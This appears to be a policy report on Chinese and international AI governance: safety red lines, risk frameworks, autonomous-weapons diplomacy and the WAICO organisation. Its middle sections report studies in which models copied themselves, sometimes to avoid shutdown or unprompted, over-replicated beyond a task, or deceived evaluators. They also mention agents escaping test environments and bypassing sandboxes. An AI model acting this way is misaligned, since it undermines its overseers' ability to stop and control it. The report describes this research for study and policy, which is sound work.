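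The red line on cyberattacks is meant to cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. Whether OpenAI's agents crossed it depends on whether the harm was "serious", and the Beijing statement sets no numerical threshold for serious harm.

The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025 but did not add to the list. Its statement asked governments to agree on red lines that are specific, practical and verifiable, and that account for both a system's capabilities and its tendency to use them. This partly addresses the problem in the Beijing text. The signatories also wanted developers of advanced systems to check them internally and allow outside evaluation before release, and to keep the ability to shut them down quickly afterwards.

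Two months later, as the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings opened, more than 200 prominent figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested examples such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the final list to governments. The call gained attention mainly for its signatories and its deadline. In September 2026, just over three months before that deadline, TC260 was still asking for research into shared norms.

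### Yellow and red thresholds

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers that is separate from TC260's framework. It uses red lines to mark levels of risk that a developer must not accept, and lower yellow lines as early warnings.

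The two lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as normal and continue to monitor it. In the yellow zone, it has to add safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both. This connects a test result to an action, which the leaders' statements never do. (Western laboratories have thresholds of a similar kind.)

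Evaluators classify a model's risk by considering where it will run, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. The same model can be a bigger risk with internet access than in a sealed laboratory.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas, and no model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) were in yellow. Most were in yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were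 in yellow.

The finding on biological and chemical risks creates a problem for Chinese companies in particular. A developer whose model is in the yellow zone is supposed to control its release, which is hard to do with open weights. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot update every copy. If "cannot rule out yellow" counts as yellow, most of the models in that test should not have been released with open weights. Neither framework seems to have stopped Chinese companies from releasing them that way.

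These results are also old by the standards of the field. An updated report from the laboratory in early 2026 used harder cyberattack scenarios and added tests of agents that change for the worse as they build up their own memory and tools. In July 2026, Concordia AI reported on the 47 frontier models it had monitored that year. According to HK01, the report found that the leading models could discover software vulnerabilities on their own and might launch attacks, and that AI had begun to improve itself recursively. HK01 gives no scores or zones, so these findings can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, but every model had been in the green zone in both areas a year earlier.

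### Tests of self-replication

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai, Yihe Fan and Min Yang of Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had already crossed a red line by copying themselves. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands and read the results, and told it to copy itself. A separate, working copy was running at the end of five of Llama's ten trials and nine of Qwen's. The models could also copy themselves to avoid a shutdown, and create a chain of copies in which each copy made another.

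The experiment establishes that both models could do the task, but ten trials per model are too few to establish that Qwen was better at it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to almost 100% for Qwen.

It is less clear whether the models crossed the Beijing red line, which covers copying without explicit human approval and assistance. Here humans had given the order and supplied the tools. The researchers could reply that the line concerns what a system is able to do, and that a system that can do something on request can often do it unasked. That is fair, but the task was also fairly easy. The model's files were already on a computer it could use, so it did not have to steal them, rent a server or hide from anyone. Both models were also free to download, and so many people had already copied Llama that one more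 copy on a laboratory computer hardly counts as an escape.

The same group answered some of this in March 2025, when it tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. In some trials a system copied itself out without being explicitly told to, which is much closer to what the red line is meant to prevent.

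Britain's AI Security Institute looked at the parts of replication that the Fudan test had left out. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) splits replication into stages, such as getting hold of the model's files, obtaining computing power and staying in operation, and tests them with 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups. When only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted, it did so in nine groups. Models could rent cloud servers and copy files past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

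Another study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead measured how inclined agents were to copy themselves. The researchers gave agents ordinary jobs in which making extra copies was a legitimate tool, such as keeping an online service running as traffic rose and fell. They then watched for agents that made more copies than the job needed without being told to. Under pressure, more than half of the 21 models exceeded the study's safety threshold. The researchers chose that threshold, a score of 0.5, themselves, so the exact share above it matters less than the study's design.

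All these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the escapes that TC260 cites in version 3.0 involve real isolation and real outside systems. The experiments' scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

### Which lines the state has adopted

The Chinese government has adopted much of the scientists' list of dangers but has not made any of their five red lines a binding limit on AI systems. Version 3.0 of its safety framework lists the risks that models will take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and carry out cyberattacks on their own. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 included self-copying, and Sheehan and Singer found that 2.0 also covered weapons misuse.

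TC260's framework treats a model's deception of its testers as a risk and recommends measures for managing it. The Beijing statement sets a stricter limit, a red line under which no model should exist that can consistently deceive its testers.

The regulators seem to be moving closer to the scientists' concerns. On 1 September 2026, according to Outlook India, senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real outside systems. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first of its kind in the world.

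Such a standard could turn some of these warnings into limits that products can be tested against, but only if the drafters set pass marks, such as how reliably an agent must stop when told to. It would probably cover shutdown and unauthorised access more easily than weapons, since a chatbot that isn't an agent can still help someone design a pathogen.

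## China's position on autonomous weapons and military AI

TC260 and the CAC write rules for companies, while China has set out its position on weapons mainly in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The treaty's members have argued about lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Some of these weapons do not use AI, and many military drones do not count as autonomous weapons because a human operator still chooses the target.

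### The papers of 2021 and 2022

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military AI as a whole. In it, China asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and not to seek "absolute military advantage". China also wants humans to bear final responsibility, operators to be trained, and armies not to use technologies prematurely if they could have serious consequences. Li Song, then China's arms control ambassador, presented the paper in Geneva and called on great powers to restrain their development of AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

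The paper requires "relevant" weapon systems to be under human control, but countries need only make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. China did not specify which weapons are relevant.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have five characteristics. China suggested a legal instrument against such weapons, modelled on the protocol that bans blinding lasers. It had already proposed the same definition in 2018, according to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which calls the definition "somewhat narrow".

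A loitering drone is a good test of how narrow China's position on autonomous weapons is. It circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives on the target and explodes. Suppose an army unit sends one to look for air-defence radars. The drone attacks any radar it recognises without human approval, but its operator can call it back at any point before it strikes.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's 2022 paper | Does the recallable drone have it? |
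|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries a big enough charge, or other means, to kill. | Yes. |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task. | Arguable. Nobody approves the attack, but the operator could intervene. |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started. | No. The operator can recall it. |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. | No. It attacks only what it recognises as a radar. |
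| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected. | No. Its software stays the same throughout the flight. |

The drone has at most two of the characteristics that the ban requires, lethality and autonomy, so it falls well outside the ban. It probably does not even count as autonomous in the Chinese sense, because a glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives that characteristic as "full autonomy". A weapon that can be recalled is not prohibited, however many targets it chooses for itself. Misidentifying targets would not bring the drone under the ban either, because a drone that mistook a civilian weather radar for a military one would still be choosing between targets.

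China's paper has no rule for a radar-hunting drone that carries on alone after the enemy jams its radio link. The drone is lethal and no human can control or stop it, but the proposed ban does not cover it because it targets only radars and does not learn during its mission. Nor does it meet China's requirements for an "acceptable" weapon, which must always be under human control, allow humans to suspend it at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. The case is realistic, since armies routinely jam drones and autonomy is an obvious way around jamming. China itself wrote that the main purpose of autonomy is to make weapons less dependent on people and outside resources.

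Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already violate humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. The "evolution" criterion would be hard to apply because an inspector would have to establish what humans had expected of the weapon. China acknowledged part of this problem and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It also described the list as "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be unacceptable, adding more would narrow the ban rather than make it stricter.

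China argues that the ban should be narrow because autonomy in one part of finding and attacking a target does not necessarily cause indiscriminate harm. It wrote that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. For acceptable weapons, it wants each country to choose measures suited to its national situation.

### How the American, European and UN standards compare

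The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets the American standard for autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. "Appropriate" might mean approving every strike with one weapon and choosing only the area and time with another. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as a US official explained to Breaking Defense (2023), which dates the first version to 2012.

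The US directive regulates how the Pentagon develops and uses weapons. Developers have to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) adds that the directive limits the area in which a weapon operates and requires that people can stop it. The recallable drone could therefore meet the American standard too, if it passed the tests. The clearest difference from China's papers is that the directive applies to the US armed forces, while China's 2021 and 2022 papers describe what countries in general should do and do not disclose what Chinese commanders must do.

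The 2023 wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. Gallego feared that a hasty revision would shorten testing and lead to American weapons hitting American troops. Also in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's main phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into its draft of the annual defence bill. If that provision became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase by itself.

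In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revision of American targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor it. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future war will require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be accurate, because the new passages are in a chapter about the future.

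A weapon that starts an attack while a human watches, ready to stop it, would probably also be acceptable under China's 2022 paper. The US and Chinese governments are closer on this point than their criticism of each other suggests.

European governments do not share one position. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and Britain resisted binding rules. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, however, lists France and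 Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Perhaps both governments wanted negotiations but would have accepted a weaker result.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has gone further. In October 2023 he asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups. At the opening of the 2026 conference he said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line". He wants a two-tier treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, though people often describe this as a call for a ban. China's 2022 paper has the same structure, so he and China disagree about how many weapons to prohibit.

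The Stop Killer Robots coalition would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. That rule might allow the radar-hunting drone, with restrictions. The coalition would ban a version that targeted soldiers, even if its operator could easily recall it. China asked the CCW's experts to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, but did not use that distinction in its own definition, so both drones would be acceptable under its scheme.

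### Three summits on responsible military AI

Outside the UN, a group of governments has held summits on the responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" and China did not.

Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 participating countries signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, had told the meeting that countries should uphold "a bottom line of prudence and responsibility" and keep weapons under human control.

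According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run newspaper Beijing Daily, thinks China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had started earlier. He adds that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. He thinks the United States refused because it wanted to protect its lead and keep its options open.

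The objection to vagueness is odd because "prudence and responsibility" is no more precise than "responsible use". Jin's point about needing room is more convincing, partly because it does not make China look good. He also mentions that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, so each might hold back while its rival did not.

### The UN votes and the November 2026 talks

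In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations; Russia and India voted against. The resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but it would not have restricted any weapons. The abstention therefore looks very cautious for a government that had suggested a ban the year before, though one vote from 2023 is weak evidence of China's current position.

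The committee has approved similar resolutions since, with 156 votes in favour in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and 163 in the coalition's latest count, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November 2025 it also approved two resolutions on military AI, one of them about the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. (Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions.)

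China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, where every decision needs consensus. This appeals to any military power because no rule can pass without its agreement. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention "the most appropriate forum" and asks for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper covers the whole convention, not just autonomous weapons, and does not repeat China's 2022 proposal for a ban.

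By the review conference, a group of government experts had agreed by consensus on elements for an instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners thought this was enough to begin negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations had to talk informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of work on voluntary guidelines. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, the parties agreed on a text under which they will "elaborate" an instrument and the experts will report in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had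 refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is one possible way to distinguish between the two.

Stanciuc names Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States as states that resisted binding rules alongside Russia. China is not on the list, but that does not mean it argued for a treaty. As long as Russia was willing to block a treaty openly, other governments with doubts did not need to voice them.

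### The defence ministry's remarks and China's own programmes

In March 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about reports that the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had demanded that technology companies let the military use their AI without restrictions. The reporter also cited reports that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

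Spokesperson Jiang Bin said that "human primacy" must be upheld in military AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He criticised unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He also objected to letting AI "excessively" affect decisions in war, which leaves room for it to have considerable influence on them.

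Xinhua's report is a poor guide to the dispute itself because it names no company and includes no American reply. The dispute in the United States was about whether a company may set conditions on how the armed forces use its product. In Xinhua's account, Jiang did not discuss whether a Chinese company could refuse the same demand from the Chinese armed forces, which would be the most important comparison. The human-control part of his answer had already appeared in China's 2021 paper and in a submission to the UN, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), though the submission omits the line about suspending weapons at any time. Trump and Xi discussed the subject themselves in November 2026 and reached an understanding on military decisions.

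Chinese officials openly acknowledge that their forces are adopting AI. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang said that China would "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, while staying out of an arms race. In a June 2026 speech, the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked for all relevant weapons to remain under human control, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

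Kania (2020) warned in *“AI weapons” in Chinese military innovation* that AI weapons could spread to militaries with little regard for the law of war, and advised the US government to monitor China's development of them. China displayed unmanned aircraft, underwater drones and ground robots at its military parade in September 2025.

This is good evidence that China is building military AI and intends to continue, but much weaker evidence about how autonomous the weapons are. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a setting in the software. A foreign government therefore could not confirm from a parade, or even a captured drone, that China keeps its weapons under human control in practice.

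The programmes are also consistent with the position in China's papers. In 2022 China wrote that acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy", so that position allows it to field large numbers of autonomous drones as long as someone can stop them.

### Whether the position costs China anything

Critics have long argued that China gives up nothing. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed China's 2021 paper as "gibberish". The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI* argued that Beijing started the discussion to present itself as a responsible international player.

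The 2022 paper, with its more precise definition, mostly strengthens their case. China offered to prohibit a weapon that hardly any army would buy, left each country to regulate other autonomous weapons itself, and prefers a forum where a single country's objection can block a treaty. China also benefits because its officials can contrast its support for human control with reports of how the American military uses AI, as Jiang did in March, without withdrawing any weapon from service.

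In China's defence, the protocol on blinding lasers shows that a narrow ban can be worthwhile. States could agree to it partly because it prohibited one kind of weapon without restricting other military lasers. Governments that would veto a broad ban on autonomous weapons might likewise accept a narrow one, which states could widen later. The United States tests its weapons under a more detailed directive, but it opposed legally binding rules at the 2026 conference, whereas China had at least suggested a legal ban in 2022.

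China's description of an acceptable weapon would also restrict its own military if it became law. Requiring that a weapon can be suspended "at any time" would rule out drones that keep operating after their communications are jammed, and any weapon that goes silent after launch to avoid detection. An army might badly want such weapons in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would try to cut each other's communications. But China has offered this only as a description, with each country deciding how to apply it. The critics are right about the position as it stands, but their criticism would no longer hold if China asked for the suspension requirement to become a binding rule in the talks that run to 2028.

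## China's proposals for global AI governance and the American refusal

China wants the UN to be the main forum for civilian AI as well as for autonomous weapons. But the AI organisation it has founded is independent of the UN and will be based in Shanghai. The Trump administration objects to the UN's new AI bodies and recruits countries for its own partnerships.

### From an initiative to an organisation

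Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Besides the principles on human control, the initiative covers relations between states. In it, China argues that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China also opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI.

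The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan's 13 points turn the Initiative's principles into tasks, such as building data centres, sharing data, agreeing technical standards and training people in developing countries. The point on safety calls for governments to assess risks, sort AI systems by risk level and share information about threats, but it sets no limit that every system must stay within.

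On the same day, the Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). In 2025, Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That autumn, Xi told leaders of the 21-economy Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that WAICO could set governance rules. The Greek news site Liberal.gr described his remarks as a bid to make China a counterweight to the United States.

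By the time governments signed the agreement in July 2026, the emphasis was on cooperation. CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) calls WAICO a platform for exchange and says that joining will put no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. The wording allows for necessary constraints, but CCTV does not name any.

### What WAICO is so far

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It binds a country only after that country ratifies or accepts it.

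China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that China would keep working to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Officials were already calling WAICO "established" in August, so that word is poor evidence that it has staff or a budget.

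Russia has accepted the agreement too. The Russian agency Tatar-inform reported that the government told the foreign ministry to notify China, which as depositary keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

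The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. The United States, Canada and Australia were not among them. Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* adds Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Serbia and South Africa, among others. Eight more governments signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The group is more varied than a list of China's close partners, since it includes Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies that also deal extensively with Washington.

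CCTV lists three areas of work for WAICO. The priority is to help countries build their own AI abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO will also match countries that need AI with others that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Finally, it will support the UN's role and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology.

Safety is not one of these areas of work, although Xinhua reports that WAICO is meant to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The official descriptions give WAICO no power to inspect a laboratory, investigate an incident or order a developer to stop. If its members' AI agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, WAICO would have no evident role.

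Technical standards are the most plausible way for WAICO to contribute to AI safety. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising them among WAICO's main functions. A common test of whether an AI agent stops when told would be useful in any country that buys agents from abroad. But harmonised standards can just as easily cover matters unrelated to safety, such as file formats.

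### China's position in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, gave the fullest recent account of China's position at a meeting in Xi'an. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, attended. *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) followed the four themes of Xi's July speech.

On development, Sun asked countries to encourage open source, keep supply chains stable and "effectively break resource bottlenecks for all countries". He also offered to share the opportunities of China's growth. His most practical point, made under culture, was that China helps other countries develop models in their own languages. Developers often have too little digital text to train a good model in a less widely used language. Companies have little reason to fix this for a small market, so a government programme could help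 substantially.

On safety, Sun repeated Xi's sentence about human control and said that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure. He wanted countries to work together against "abuses and malicious use" of AI by people, but said little about systems that escape their operators' control. He cited China's domestic rules as evidence that the country takes safety seriously, but proposed no international test, red line or inspection.

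Translators again disagree on how to render what is probably Xi's phrase about the *anquan* bottom line. In the English version from Sun's ministry, Sun asks countries to "consolidate the security bulwark". A second English version on Fudan University's website, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), uses "strengthen the safety baseline".

On the day of the WAICO signing, spokesperson Lin Jian objected explicitly, saying China "opposes drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Sun was milder and did not use the word "blockade", but warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources. Both statements were obviously aimed at the American restrictions on chip exports, which InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για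 νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) also treats as the background to Xi's July speech.

China combines calls for AI access for poor countries with opposition to export controls, which lets its diplomats present the removal of chip controls as a matter of global fairness. The main beneficiaries, though, would be Chinese companies training frontier models. A country like Tanzania is more likely to be held back by the price of computing power and electricity than by chip controls. The two goals overlap, since Chinese companies with more chips could sell more cheap AI services abroad.

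Sun called the UN "the main channel for global AI governance" and asked for "universally accepted international rules", with more representation for developing countries. He also listed WAICO among China's contributions, but did not explain how it and the UN would divide the work. In 2023 China had supported talks on an institution within the UN, but WAICO is outside the UN. China may have found it quicker to work outside the UN, since 29 willing governments can sign a treaty without persuading the other members.

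### Who signed at the AI summits

Alongside the UN, governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023. China and the United States agreed on the same text at two of them.

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity | Did not sign | Signed |
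| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's benefits, access and trustworthiness | Signed | Signed |

(The Seoul meeting in the table is separate from the summit on military AI there four months later.)

The United States changed its approach between the Seoul and Paris summits, after Trump took office. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States did not sign the summit statement. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

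The return to agreement in New Delhi has limited significance. Like the Bletchley declaration, the New Delhi declaration was voluntary, but it dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI, which both governments like to promise, while Bletchley's subject was the possibility of catastrophic harm. Getting both governments to sign became easier as the text moved away from catastrophic harm.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

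In August 2025, through resolution 79/325, the General Assembly set up two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

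In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China supports both bodies, and Sun praised them in August as platforms for building consensus.

The American vote is more revealing than it may look. A panel that only writes reports cannot regulate a company or slow down a laboratory, so fear of regulation does not fully explain the opposition. The US delegation's complaint was that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. It therefore seems to object to the UN having a central role in AI at all, perhaps because a report can become the basis for rules later. (Climate negotiators use the reports of a similar scientific panel in this way.)

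This was a change from 2024, when the Assembly adopted both an American and a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote. The American one, adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities.

### American partnerships and the reported letters

The Trump administration prefers to work with chosen partners. Its AI plan of July 2025 proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to allied countries. The plan also said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that China was trying to influence their standards. In December 2025 the administration launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips.

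These arrangements offer countries some of what WAICO offers, including technology, investment and membership in a group. CCTV says that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else. But in August 2026, reports said that the US government intended to write to the countries that had signed its AI opportunity partnership declaration. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, it would ask them not to belong to both American initiatives and other mechanisms that conflict with those initiatives.

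The evidence that Washington sent the letters, or that it considers WAICO a conflicting mechanism, is thin. 24 Chasa describes Lin Jian's response to a question about the reports, in which he opposed dividing countries into camps and urged everyone to give up zero-sum thinking, but this exchange establishes neither claim. If both are true, the pressure would fall mainly on countries that want both American chips and Chinese training. A government that mostly runs free Chinese models on its own servers would have less to lose.

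### Trump at APEC

Trump gave his clearest refusal on 19 November 2026, in a speech to APEC leaders at the summit China hosted in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his administration's term for AI in general, short for "super intelligence" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He added that the United States would not allow such regulation.

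He also said that "we have to watch it", and called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. So he accepts that AI has risks but leaves open who should manage them. The speech would be compatible with national rules, company safeguards and direct talks with Beijing. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* reports his repeated warnings that broad international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

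Trump did not define "globalist regulation", and the phrase is hard to match to anything China has proposed. As Chinese officials describe it, WAICO would not regulate anyone. The closest match is Sun's call for universally accepted rules, which does not yet include any specific rules. Both governments therefore leave their developers free of binding international limits, though China's regulators already impose binding rules at home.

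APEC's work on AI shows that the United States will accept some non-binding texts. At the 2025 summit in South Korea, members approved a joint declaration and agreements that covered AI, Liberal.gr reports. Trump had already flown home, but APEC works by consensus, so the American delegation must at least have been willing to let these non-binding texts through.

Two days before his 2026 speech, the Chinese chair of the APEC officials' meeting, Chen Xu, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. They had discussed safe deployment and responsible application, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Chen was speaking for the host and did not explain what the consensus required.

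### Influence for China or a voice for poorer countries

China starts with a lot of influence over WAICO. It proposed the organisation, provides the headquarters and keeps the treaty, and no other member that officials have named builds frontier models on China's scale. When WAICO matches countries that need AI with suppliers, most of the suppliers will probably be Chinese.

Standards could have a longer effect. China already has a national standard for the identity of AI agents. If WAICO recommended a similar one and a ministry in Togo wrote it into a contract, Chinese agents would meet the requirement immediately, while an American company would have to adapt its product for a small customer. The dependence that Kendra Schaefer expects free Chinese models to create would then extend to standards.

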